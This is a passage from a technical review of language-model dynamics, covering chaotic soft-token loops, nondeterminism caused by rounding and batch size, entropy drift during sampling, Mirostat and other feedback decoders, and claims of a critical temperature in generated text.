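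The proofs cover the exact stored weights, all 24 layers and the whole vocabulary, but they rely on the software being correct, and an independent checker repeated only part of the calculation. The regions proved to lead to the two coexisting loops have radii below 10^−204, far below the rounding error of any ordinary run, though simulations suggest much larger basins. The evidence for chaos is still only numerical.

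### The batch-layout experiment

A graphics processor usually handles several requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and that order affects how the sums are rounded. Jones used this to test whether real rounding errors grow as the Lyapunov exponents predict. He ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic settings of Qwen2.5-0.5B twice from the same start in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the runs were grouped into batches.

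The two runs eventually differed by more than 1 per cent at 190 of the chaotic settings but only 10 of the periodic ones. In the last 500 of the 1,500 steps, the printed text differed in 173 chaotic cases and 7 periodic ones. When he kept the batch shapes the same, repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical.

The exponents also roughly predicted when the runs would separate. For example, at an exponent of 0.3 per step, a difference of 10^−16 reaches 1 per cent after about 107 steps. But the contrast depends on high precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the states separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including periodic ones.

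Jones also tested Soft Thinking with its growing context. On 256 school mathematics problems, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. When he fed both runs the same recorded soft tokens, only 6 per cent changed. Much of the difference therefore came from feeding each run's own soft tokens back into the model. But the model solved at most 30 per cent of the problems with Soft Thinking, compared with 89 per cent when it reasoned in ordinary text with greedy decoding.

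Three models trained for reasoning solved 74 to 90 per cent of the problems, and the batch change altered 14.5 to 28.9 per cent of their Soft Thinking answers. Nearly all these changes occurred on problems where the reasoning or the answer reached its length limit. Among problems that finished in both runs, only 3 of 480 answers changed, so rounding affects completed reasoning much less than the overall rates suggest.

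### More context and random draws

Jones did nearly all the detailed work on loops, doublings and proofs in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a one-token window. He tested longer windows in Qwen2.5-7B. The loop was chaotic at a third of the temperatures tested when the window held only the latest soft token, and at more than four-fifths when it held the last 8 or 16. The short window therefore does not cause the chaos, although these tests still used a window of fixed length.

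Random draws made the slow passages much shorter. Jones replaced the exact average over the vocabulary with the average embedding of several randomly drawn tokens, and fed that back. Near the "is it" fold, the average length of a nearly periodic stretch fell from 120 steps to 7.8 with 8 draws and 10.5 with 64. Using 64 draws instead of 8 makes the random error in the average about 2.8 times smaller, but the stretches were still far shorter than with the exact average. With a single draw per step, as in ordinary sampling, they became rare. The passage forecasts therefore do not apply to sampled text, even with the one-token window.

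Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic. Chaos in the map also did not predict worse answers in ordinary use. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared after he controlled for problem difficulty.

### What happens to the mixture

Soft Thinking works as intended only if a soft token preserves the alternatives it contains. To test this, Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, blended the embeddings of three words such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", with half the weight on the first, and asked the model what colour the result was. The model gave "red" an average probability of 99.5 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent that would match the blend.

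Part of the distortion comes from the design of the network and part from training. Backour tested 1,000 questions with two-word mixtures, using a scale on which 1 meant the mixture was perfectly preserved and 0 meant a complete switch to the heavier word. The trained Qwen3.5 models scored from 0.63 at 0.8 billion parameters down to 0.13 at 27 billion. Untrained networks of the same design scored from 0.82 down to 0.61.

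The softmax would cause trouble even in a network that carried mixtures through perfectly. Suppose two branches, A and B, compete, and *u* is the weight on A minus the weight on B. Backour shows that

*u*(next) = tanh((*b* + *L u*)/2)

where *b* is a preference for one token that both branches share, and *L*, the coupling, measures how strongly their preferences differ. With *b* at zero, this is the earlier two-token map with *L*/2 in place of 1/*T*. The critical coupling is therefore 2, just as the critical temperature was 1.

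In an invented example, each branch gives its own token a probability of 0.99, so *L* is about 4.6. A mixture of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B then becomes 71 per cent A after one step, 88 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. If each branch gives its own token a probability of only 0.8, *L* is about 1.4, and the share of A falls to 57, 55 and 53 per cent over the same three steps. Both cases lose the original proportions, because one branch comes to dominate in the first and all mixtures approach the same blend in the second.

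In runs of 50 steps on Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, Backour found couplings mostly above 2, the range in which the heavier branch grows. He ran the two branches separately and mixed their logits himself, so the experiment isolates the effect of the softmax. The result fits an earlier finding from *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, as described in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025), that models given soft tokens mostly follow the most probable one. It also fits a control in Jones's batch test, where feeding back only the most probable token changed 17.6 per cent of answers, which is not clearly different from the 21 per cent changed by feeding back full mixtures.

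Backour's equation cannot produce Jones's chaos if *L* and *b* stay constant and *L* is positive. The map then always increases with *u*, and an increasing map of one variable can only move towards a fixed point. Chaos requires the fuller interaction between the network and many tokens. Jones's loops also show that a soft token can remain a mixture indefinitely. But an attracting loop returns to its own proportions after a small disturbance, so it does not preserve the initial proportions.

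Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains models to reason with soft tokens, and warns that reasoning may degrade or repeat when the soft tokens are unlike those the model was trained on. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) replaces the full vocabulary with a smaller learned set of vectors, which need not correspond to words. Coconut, a method that trains models to reason in hidden states, feeds the final hidden state back as the next input. This bypasses the softmax, which removes the factor Σ_*p*/*T* from Jones's derivative, so his account of competing tokens does not apply. Huginn, a model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly until its hidden state settles, also lacks this factor in its loop. Jones found convergence and an oscillating instability in Huginn, but no chaos.

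## Whether tiny differences in input or arithmetic grow

In Jones's soft-token loop, rounding errors grow at some settings until two runs from the same start produce different text. Ordinary models also often give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, although feeding back a single token at each step might be expected to stop small errors from building up.

Two generated texts can diverge for three reasons. At temperatures above zero, the sampler may draw different tokens. The input may differ, sometimes in a part the user never sees, such as a date that the software inserts. The computer may also round its sums differently. If decoding is greedy and a check shows that the input tokens are identical, any difference between the texts must come from the computation.

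### How the order of a sum changes a token

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds each sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the fours first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A network's logits depend on an enormous number of such sums. Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a BF16 logit can be 20 or 20.125 but nothing in between.

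In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post for Thinking Machines, Horace He traces changes in the order of addition to batch size. With a large batch, each core of the processor can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user can't control, so the same prompt can get different replies at different times of day.

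*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had given the more common explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. He objects that the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives identical bits every time, and that a language model's usual computation contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. In a small test that supports him, Khan and R (2026, *Vega-Fafnir*) ran Qwen3-0.6B twice on 60 prompts, one prompt at a time, and got the same 60 texts.

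Under greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit. If *z_a* is the leading token's logit, *z_b* is a rival's, and the errors in them are Δ*_a* and Δ*_b*, the rival overtakes when

Δ*_b* − Δ*_a* > *z_a* − *z_b*

as Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, point out. Equal errors in both logits have no effect. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. The other run gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.125 and the second to a tie, so a single step on the BF16 scale could account for the change.

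Such near ties are rare, but the longer a text is, the more likely it is to contain one. If one token in a thousand is a near tie, the probability that a 1,000-token text contains none is 0.999^1000, or 0.37. About 63 per cent of such texts therefore contain at least one, as do 99 per cent of 5,000-token texts.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured both quantities that determine whether a token flips. Moving a BF16 model to a different type of processor shifted the gap between the top two logits by a median of 0.063, and about 1 per cent of positions had a gap below 0.1. Only a shift in the right direction can flip a token, so they estimate the chance of a flip at each token, *p*, as half the probability that the shift exceeds the gap. The chance that a text of *L* tokens diverges is then 1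 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. From their figures, *p* is roughly 0.002 to 0.005, so at least 85 per cent of 1,000-token texts should diverge. Across 18 combinations of model, task and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5, which is good agreement for a formula that treats tokens as independent.

### How often rounding changes the text

He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The remaining variety came from later forks. A few forks are enough, since seven two-way forks in a row can lead to 128 texts.

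He then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation. The batch-invariant routines are slower. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Khan and R compared 128-token texts from Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 with texts that the same model generated one prompt at a time. Running four prompts together changed 69 per cent of 150 texts, and padding the prompt with filler tokens that the network ignores changed 68 per cent. Across these tests and one of a faster decoding method, they found 296 points where a text first diverged, and at all of them the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other. Only 11 per cent of all positions had a gap that small.

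Widening the gap between a model's top two logits also reduces divergence, which suggests that narrow gaps are part of the cause. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a model to widen this gap. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, divergence between batch sizes fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

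Yuan and colleagues measured how benchmark scores varied when they ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. In BF16, its accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With FP32, a 32-bit format, the variation on AIME disappeared.

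### Different words and different answers

A flipped token may not change anything important. For example, "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City. Du and colleagues measured wording and outcomes separately when they switched models from BF16 to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format.

| Source and model | What changed | Texts that differed | Effect on answers |
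|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, Qwen3-235B | Batch size | 80 versions in 1,000 replies | Not measured |
| Yuan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 | Processors and batch size | Over 90% | Accuracy varied by 1.04 points (standard deviation) |
| Du and colleagues, TinyLlama-1.1B on GSM8K | Number format | 59% | 42% of final answers differed |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K | Number format | 82% | 19% switched between right and wrong |
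| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems | Number format | 74% | 2.4% of test outcomes differed |

Programs can differ in their variable names or comments and still pass the same tests, which may explain the contrast in the last row. Average scores can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change. Of 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its accuracy was 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16. More than 19 per cent of its answers may have changed, because two wrong answers can also differ. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66 per cent of the problems in its normal chat format, switched between right and wrong on only 2 per cent.

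All these tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results don't show how often rounding changes the meaning of an essay or the plot of a story. Most of the models are also small, and larger ones may have fewer near ties on problems that are easy for them.

### Small changes to the prompt

Replacing a word is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error, because it replaces a whole embedding. But a change that is large for the network can look irrelevant to a person. Cooper and colleagues found an example by accident. The software around Llama-3.2-3B inserts the current date before the user's message. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts gave different outputs on different processors, when the outputs would otherwise have matched. The date is irrelevant to solving a mathematics problem, but they counted changed token sequences, so we can't tell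 how many solutions changed.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) that assigning the model a persona turned 13.78 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones. This is weak evidence about trivial edits, because a persona is an instruction to behave differently.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) measured how a story's opening affects its content. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, was asked for a love story about a nurse, with the opening fixed in advance. When the opening left the nurse's gender open, the model typically wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Making the nurse male in the opening produced more stories about same-sex couples, while making the nurse female hardly changed the mix.

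Simple probability explains the asymmetry. Suppose 95 per cent of the stories would have had a female nurse anyway. Fixing that detail removes only the other 5 per cent, so it can change the probability of any plot by at most five percentage points. Making the nurse male keeps only that 5 per cent, and those stories may be very different from the rest. The effect of a word therefore depends partly on how likely the model was to write it.

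### Tokens that redirect the text

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) defines a forking token as one whose replacement with a likely alternative would greatly change the outcome of the text. The paper's hypothesis is that such tokens exist but that most replacements affect only surface features. To test a token, one can hold the earlier text fixed, generate many continuations from each alternative, and compare the outcomes. If 80 per cent of continuations reach the right answer after one token and 30 per cent after the other, the token is a forking token. With figures of 80 and 79 per cent, the choice probably affects only the wording.

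*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems. In one, the model writes "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then leaves the birthday host out of the count. A modified version of the model, with a weaker preference for common words, writes "invited" instead of the comma and reaches the right answer. In each example, the original model ranked the better token second or third. But the modification stayed in place after the two outputs diverged, so it may have affected later tokens too. A cleaner test would insert "invited" and let the original model continue.

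Rounding can flip a token only when the top logits are nearly tied, and the flip changes the answer only if the new token also sends the text in a different direction.

### Branching or chaos

When a token flips, two texts that were identical suddenly differ, but the numbers behind them may already have been diverging with the sustained exponential growth that chaos requires. Suppose a program runs the logistic map at μ = 4 and prints "L" whenever the population is below one half and "R" otherwise. Two nearby trajectories would produce the same letters for a while and then different ones, even though the gap between them had been doubling on average at each step. To tell whether a flipped token follows such growth or a sudden jump in the numbers, one has to look at the numbers before the texts split.

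Islam and colleagues added tiny perturbations to the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, ran a single pass through the network, and divided the change in the final hidden state by the size of the perturbation. They describe three regimes. In the stable regime, the perturbation is so small that rounding removes it and the output does not change. In the regime they call chaotic, the output jumps irregularly and the ratio can exceed a million. In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation is large enough that its real effect outweighs the rounding. More precise number formats moved the boundaries but did not remove the regimes.

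The enormous ratios can arise from rounding, so they are not evidence of chaos in the usual sense. Suppose the network multiplies small changes by 600 and rounding adds a jump of 0.0001 to the output. A perturbation of 10^−10 then gives a ratio of about a million, even though the output has barely moved, because the jump stays the same size while the perturbation shrinks. When Islam and colleagues averaged over many slightly perturbed runs, the ratio in the most sensitive direction settled near 600, close to the true derivative of 615. They speculate that such instability explains failures in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not test this.

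The design of a transformer also limits how far rounding errors can grow from token to token. While two runs choose the same tokens, each new step starts from exactly the same embedding. Earlier errors survive in the vectors stored for previous positions, and they can change the text. When Khan and R recomputed doubtful tokens one at a time but reused the stored vectors, 58 of 100 texts still differed from the reference. When they recomputed the stored vectors as well, none did. But attention passes information only from lower layers to higher ones, so an error can go through each layer at most once before it reaches the logits. A network with 32 layers has 32 chances to amplify it, however long the text is. An error can return to the first layer only by changing the chosen token. In Jones's loop, by contrast, the soft token carries every small error back to the first layer.

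The two explanations also predict different effects from a smaller rounding error. If an initial difference δ in the logits grows exponentially at a rate λ per token, it reaches size 1 after about ln(1/δ)/λ tokens. With occasional branching, the chance of a flip at each token is proportional to δ, so the average wait for a flip is proportional to 1/δ. The table assumes that λ is 0.1 and that, as Cooper and colleagues found, 1 per cent of positions have a gap below 0.1.

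| Shift in the logits | Wait under chaos | Average wait under occasional branching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (typical of BF16) | 28 tokens | 330 tokens |
| 0.006 | 51 tokens | 3,300 tokens |
| 0.00002 (typical of FP32) | 108 tokens | 1 million tokens |

The measurements clearly favour branching. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, 31 to 100 per cent of problems diverged between processors in BF16, but at most 0.51 per cent did in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). Yuan and colleagues found that, for all four models, each AIME answer had exactly the same length on all 12 set-ups in FP32. These texts are long, since the reasoning models' answer lengths in BF16 had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. If λ were even 0.01, FP32 errors would reach size 1 after about 1,100 tokens.

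Khan and R also fed the same tokens to runs that were computed differently and checked where the top choice differed. The gap between the top two logits predicted where this happened almost perfectly, while position in the text didn't help. Under chaos, the top choice should change more easily at later positions. Their texts were only 128 tokens long, so the same test over several thousand tokens would be more decisive. If the difference in logits grew exponentially with position while the tokens stayed the same, that would be evidence of chaos. If it stayed about the same size, texts would diverge only through occasional branching.

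The equivalent test for a changed word would measure the distance in meaning between continuations of the two prompts as the texts get longer, and compare it with the distance between repeated samples from one prompt. An immediate jump in distance would suggest a fork. A distance that started small and grew exponentially until it matched the distance between unrelated texts would be closer to what Kirchner and colleagues mean by a chaotic sequence.

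## How uncertainty changes during sampling and whether it can be regulated

How often two tokens are nearly tied depends on the model's uncertainty, which changes during generation because each sampled token becomes part of the model's input. If uncertainty keeps rising, the text becomes incoherent, and if it keeps falling, the text starts to repeat itself. Several decoding methods are designed to prevent both.

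### Measures of uncertainty

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. The entropy of the next token is the surprisal to expect before the draw:

*H* = −Σ_i *p_i* log₂ *p_i*

Suppose a model allows four tokens after "The cat sat on the".

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
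|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| sofa | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| roof | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| bed | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The entropy, or average surprisal, is 1.75 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to this power, so it is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. A perplexity of 3.4 means the uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

The entropy rate extends this to a long text that the model generates itself:

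*h* = lim (1/*N*) Σ_n E[−log₂ *p*(*x_n* | earlier tokens)]

Here *N* is the length of the text, the limit takes *N* to infinity, and E is the average over texts drawn from the model. If the texts come from people instead, the same average gives the log loss, which training is designed to reduce. In the example, if people used the four words equally often, the log loss would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4, or 2.25 bits. The model's entropy is only 1.75 bits, so the model is overconfident. For a perfect model, the log loss and the entropy would be equal.

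### How a model's own text raises its entropy

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that language models of the time were more uncertain when generating text than when predicting human text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the entropy rate of its own text corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2, a rise from about 4.6 to 5.9 bits per token. Three other models showed smaller increases.

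The usual explanation is that a model in training always predicts the next token from human text. During generation it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including the odd ones, so the context looks less and less like its training data.

A low log loss does not rule this out. Let ε be the amount, in natural-logarithm units, by which a model's log loss exceeds the entropy of real language. Braverman and colleagues mix in a tiny share of uniformly random text, to exclude vanishing probabilities, and prove that the gap between log loss and entropy rate over *T* tokens is at most

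√(2ε(*T* + 1)) × (ln *V* + ln(1/ε)/*T*)

where *V* is the vocabulary size. With ε at 0.01, this limit passes ln *V*, the largest entropy possible, after about 50 tokens and from then on guarantees nothing. They also show that no better bound holds in general.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the comparison on base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Across 5,000 examples, the log loss on the real continuations stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the generated ones rose.

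Larger models did little better on prose. In the two newer families, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. If those trends continued, shrinking the gap tenfold would take a model 50 million times larger for prose and about 720 times larger for code.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a toy model that derails permanently once it generates a token it saw only once in training. If the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, the chance of drawing such a token falls as *m*^(1/α − 1), where *m* is the number of training tokens. They measured α at about 1 for the two prose datasets, which gives an exponent near zero, and at 1.5 for code, which gives −0.33. These predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, although the comparison covers only three datasets.

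The toy model also suggests that a smoothly rising average entropy in the measurements could come from sudden failures in some texts as easily as from slow drift in all of them. Suppose each token has one chance in a thousand of derailing the text, which raises the entropy from 3 bits to 8. After 500 tokens, 39 per cent of texts have derailed and the average entropy is about 5 bits, although each text is at either 3 or 8.

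Lowering the temperature below 1 brings the entropy back down, and the temperature at which entropy matches the log loss was similar for models of different sizes. Training a model to follow instructions also lowers the entropy, in some large models to below the log loss, which helps explain why chat models can write long coherent replies. But both methods raise the log loss, so the model assigns less probability to text written by people.

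### Mirostat

A fixed temperature applies the same correction however the text develops. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, use feedback instead. The user sets a target surprisal τ, and the program starts with a threshold μ of 2τ. At each step it discards the least likely candidates, draws a token from the rest, and compares that token's surprisal with the target. It then adjusts the threshold:

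μ(next) = μ − η × (surprisal − τ)

where η is the learning rate. The main version converts μ into a number of candidates to keep, on the assumption that token probabilities follow a power law. In a simpler version, the program discards every token whose surprisal exceeds μ.

Suppose the target is 3 bits, the threshold is 6 bits and the rate is 0.1, and the program draws a token with a surprisal of 5 bits. The error is 2 bits, so the threshold falls to 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.8 bits. In the simpler version, the lowest permitted probability rises from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. A token with a surprisal of 1 bit would have raised the threshold to 6.2 bits.

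The threshold adds up all past errors, so the average error after *N* tokens is exactly the total fall in the threshold divided by η*N*. With η = 0.1, if the threshold has moved by no more than 6 bits after 200 tokens, the average surprisal is within 0.3 bits of the target.

Basu and colleagues tested Mirostat on the smallest GPT-2. With top-*k* or nucleus sampling at low settings, surprisal fell over 900 tokens and repetition increased, which they call the boredom trap. At high settings, surprisal rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. Mirostat brought surprisal to its target within a few tokens and kept it there. It could not do this for targets above about 5 bits, which is GPT-2's average surprisal with no candidates removed.

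That limit matters most inside a repetition loop. Mirostat can restore candidates it had removed, but it cannot make the leading token less likely than the model does. If the model gives the next token of a loop a probability of 0.99, the expected surprisal with GPT-2's whole vocabulary available is at most 0.24 bits, far below a target of 3. Mirostat therefore has to act before a loop becomes strong. The threshold also keeps rising during the loop, and fifty such tokens would take it from 6 to about 20 bits. If the text then left the loop, the sampler could pick tokens with probabilities as low as one in a million until the threshold came down again.

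### Other ways to use entropy

Locally typical sampling, from the 2022 paper of that name, ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the current entropy and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities reach a chosen total. In the four-token example, "sofa" ranks first because its 2 bits are closest to 1.75. With a total of 0.2, the sampler keeps only "sofa", even though "mat" is twice as likely. The paper reports quality comparable to top-*k* and nucleus sampling, with less repetition. But the method has no feedback, and its standard is the model's current entropy, so the standard shifts whenever the entropy drifts.

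Cao and colleagues propose to look ahead. Their rule gives each candidate a new probability proportional to

*p*^(1 + *a*) × exp(−*a* × *F*)

where *F* is the total entropy expected in the rest of the text after that candidate, and *a* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two candidates are equally likely but one leads to 2 more units of future entropy. With *a* at 0.5, the other becomes 2.7 times as likely. If a trained predictor can estimate *F* accurately, they prove, the rule brings the entropy close to the log loss without raising the log loss. So the trade-off with diversity is not inevitable in principle. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, however, and they describe it as impractical.

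Feedback can also regulate how close the text is to a chosen concept, rather than its uncertainty. *Semantic Lenia* (Kayama, 2026) adjusts the logits according to how close the hidden state is to the concept. The adjustment pulls the text towards the concept within a certain range and repels it when it gets too close. Kayama reports that this sustained generation for more than 150 steps, whereas a constant push led to repetition within a few steps. Kayama uses variation in perplexity to detect when the text is breaking down, but the controller does not regulate it.

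### Steady surprisal and coherent text

No experiment has shown that steady surprisal makes a text coherent. A program that picks one of four words at random has a constant surprisal of 2 bits and produces nonsense. In one of Basu and colleagues' own samples, Mirostat averaged 1.83 bits against a target of 1.8, but the text was still repetitive, with several statements of who was to conduct the same project.

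In the Mirostat experiment, 43 people rated 300-token continuations of one passage, generated at average surprisals of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits. Ratings for fluency, coherence and quality were highest at 3 bits, but text from nucleus sampling received similar ratings when it had the same average surprisal. So the level of surprisal mattered, and Mirostat's advantage is that it reaches a chosen level without trial and error. The best level is not simply that of human writing, since a human-written continuation in one of the paper's examples averaged 5.3 bits.

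### Controllers that remove loops

Farid tested three controllers on GPT-2, using 40 prompts and three 200-token texts per prompt. He counted a text as repetitive if it repeated more four-token sequences than 95 per cent of human passages, and as incoherent if its average surprisal, measured by a different model, exceeded that of 90 per cent of human passages. He counted the rest as coherent. He notes that these criteria measure repetition and surprise, not meaning.

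Two of the controllers act only after a loop begins. One raises the temperature until the model is likely to escape the loop, then lowers it. The other deletes the loop back to its first token, forbids that token at that position, and resamples.

| Method | Base temperature | Exact loops | Other repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | 0.3 | 68% | 32% |
| Raise the temperature during a loop | 0.3 | 6% | 94% |
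| Delete the loop and resample | 0.5 | 0% | 91% |

At a temperature of 0.3, every text failed with or without the controller. The extra heat only turned exact loops into looser repetition.

The third controller adjusts the temperature after every token, using the last 32 tokens:

*T*(next) = *T* + 0.05 × (*r* − 0.02) − 0.01 × max(0, *I* − 3)

Here *r* is the share of four-token sequences that had already occurred in the text, and *I* is the average surprisal in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The program keeps the temperature *T* between 0.4 and 1.1. If half the sequences are repeats and the surprisal is low, the temperature rises by 0.024 per token. If no sequences repeat and *I* is 5, it falls by 0.021. From any starting temperature, the controller settled in the range where GPT-2 writes coherently. But the share of coherent texts varied between 21 and 83 per cent, compared with 82 per cent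 at a fixed temperature of 0.8.

Farid argues that the controllers change the sampling noise, but the trap is stored in the context. Once the text has repeated a phrase, further repetition is more likely, and raising the temperature doesn't remove the repeated text. He suggests instead editing the model's stored vectors or steering its hidden states.

This explanation fits the first controller well, but the second controller's results are harder to explain this way. It removes the loop from the context, yet most of its texts still became repetitive. Either the text before the loop already made repetition likely, or a temperature of 0.5 is too low for GPT-2. The second possibility is plausible because even at a fixed temperature of 0.6, fewer than a quarter of texts were coherent.

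A controller also had little room to improve on the best fixed temperature, which scored 82 per cent. By Farid's definitions, between 10 and 15 per cent of the human passages fail one test or the other, so human writing would score only 85 to 90 per cent. A test with human readers, or with longer texts, might distinguish the methods better. The score also doesn't reflect that someone has to try many values to find the best fixed temperature, while the feedback controller finds the right range without a search.

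### Whether text has a critical temperature

The range of good temperatures is narrow. GPT-2's coherent share was below 25 per cent at both 0.6 and 0.9, although two larger Pythia models stayed above 50 per cent from 0.7 to 0.9. Farid also gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. It solved 5 at a temperature of 0.2, 11 at 0.6 and 4 at 1.0. At 0.2 it never entered an exact loop, but in 13 of the 18 attempts it kept rechecking the same step until it ran out of tokens.

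Some physicists think such changes reflect a phase transition, an abrupt change in a large system's behaviour at a critical temperature, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, looked for one in Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in small models of five other languages. They generated 10,000 texts per setting with plain softmax sampling and replaced each word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another further on.

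At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation levelled off above zero, so distant parts of a text remained related. At 1.6, it fell quickly toward zero. At 1, it fell slowly, in proportion to the distance raised to the power −0.2. This kind of power law is typical of physical systems at a critical point, and human texts show power laws too.

To locate the change, Nakaishi and colleagues used the quantity

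τ_c = *N* × (variance, across texts, of the share of proper nouns)

where *N* is the length of the text. If each word were a proper noun with probability one half, independently of the others, the variance would be 0.25/*N* and τ_c would be 0.25 at any length. If half the texts contained only proper nouns and the rest none, the variance would be 0.25 and τ_c would grow in proportion to *N*. In Pythia, τ_c kept growing with length below a temperature of about 1 and levelled off above it. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared after about 128 of 143,000 steps.

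Nakaishi and colleagues report related findings by Arnold and colleagues (2024) and Sun and Haghighat (2025), who defined quantities analogous to energy and saw them change sharply with temperature. Nakaishi and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Bahamondes that placed the transition at a much lower temperature, but suspect that it concerns a different phenomenon.

Strictly speaking, a model with a finite context window and plain softmax sampling cannot have a phase transition of this kind. It always converges to one stationary distribution, so correlations must eventually die out and τ_c must level off. Shorter texts can be misleading, as the two-token chain from the Markov analysis shows. At a temperature of 0.5, with half the texts starting from each token, τ_c for token A rises from 60 at 256 tokens to 206 at 1,024, almost in proportion to length, but levels off at about 745 in very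 long texts.

Real magnets are finite too, but physicists still speak of their phase transitions because a magnet contains so many atoms that its behavior can't be distinguished from that of an infinite system. A text of a thousand words is much smaller, so the practical test is whether the boundary stays in place as texts get longer. In the two-token chain it falls, because runs are about as long as the text at a temperature of 4/ln *N*, which is 0.58 for a thousand tokens and 0.29 for a million. Farid found that the temperature needed to escape from a repetition loop also falls with the length of the text. The case for a transition would be considerably stronger if the boundary near 1 in Pythia stayed fixed over much longer texts, in models with longer context windows.

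Nakaishi and colleagues also conclude that natural language itself is critical, partly because the models fit human text best at a temperature of 1, close to the transition. But training fits the logits at that temperature, so one would expect the best fit there whether or not language is critical. Most of the text that Pythia-160M generates at a temperature of 1 is also incoherent by Farid's criteria, and the coherent share is highest at 0.8.

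Power laws can also arise in other ways, such as from the nesting of phrases within sentences. For example, *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports power-law correlations without any apparent critical temperature in artificial languages built on a fixed hierarchy.

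## Whether repetition loops are attractors

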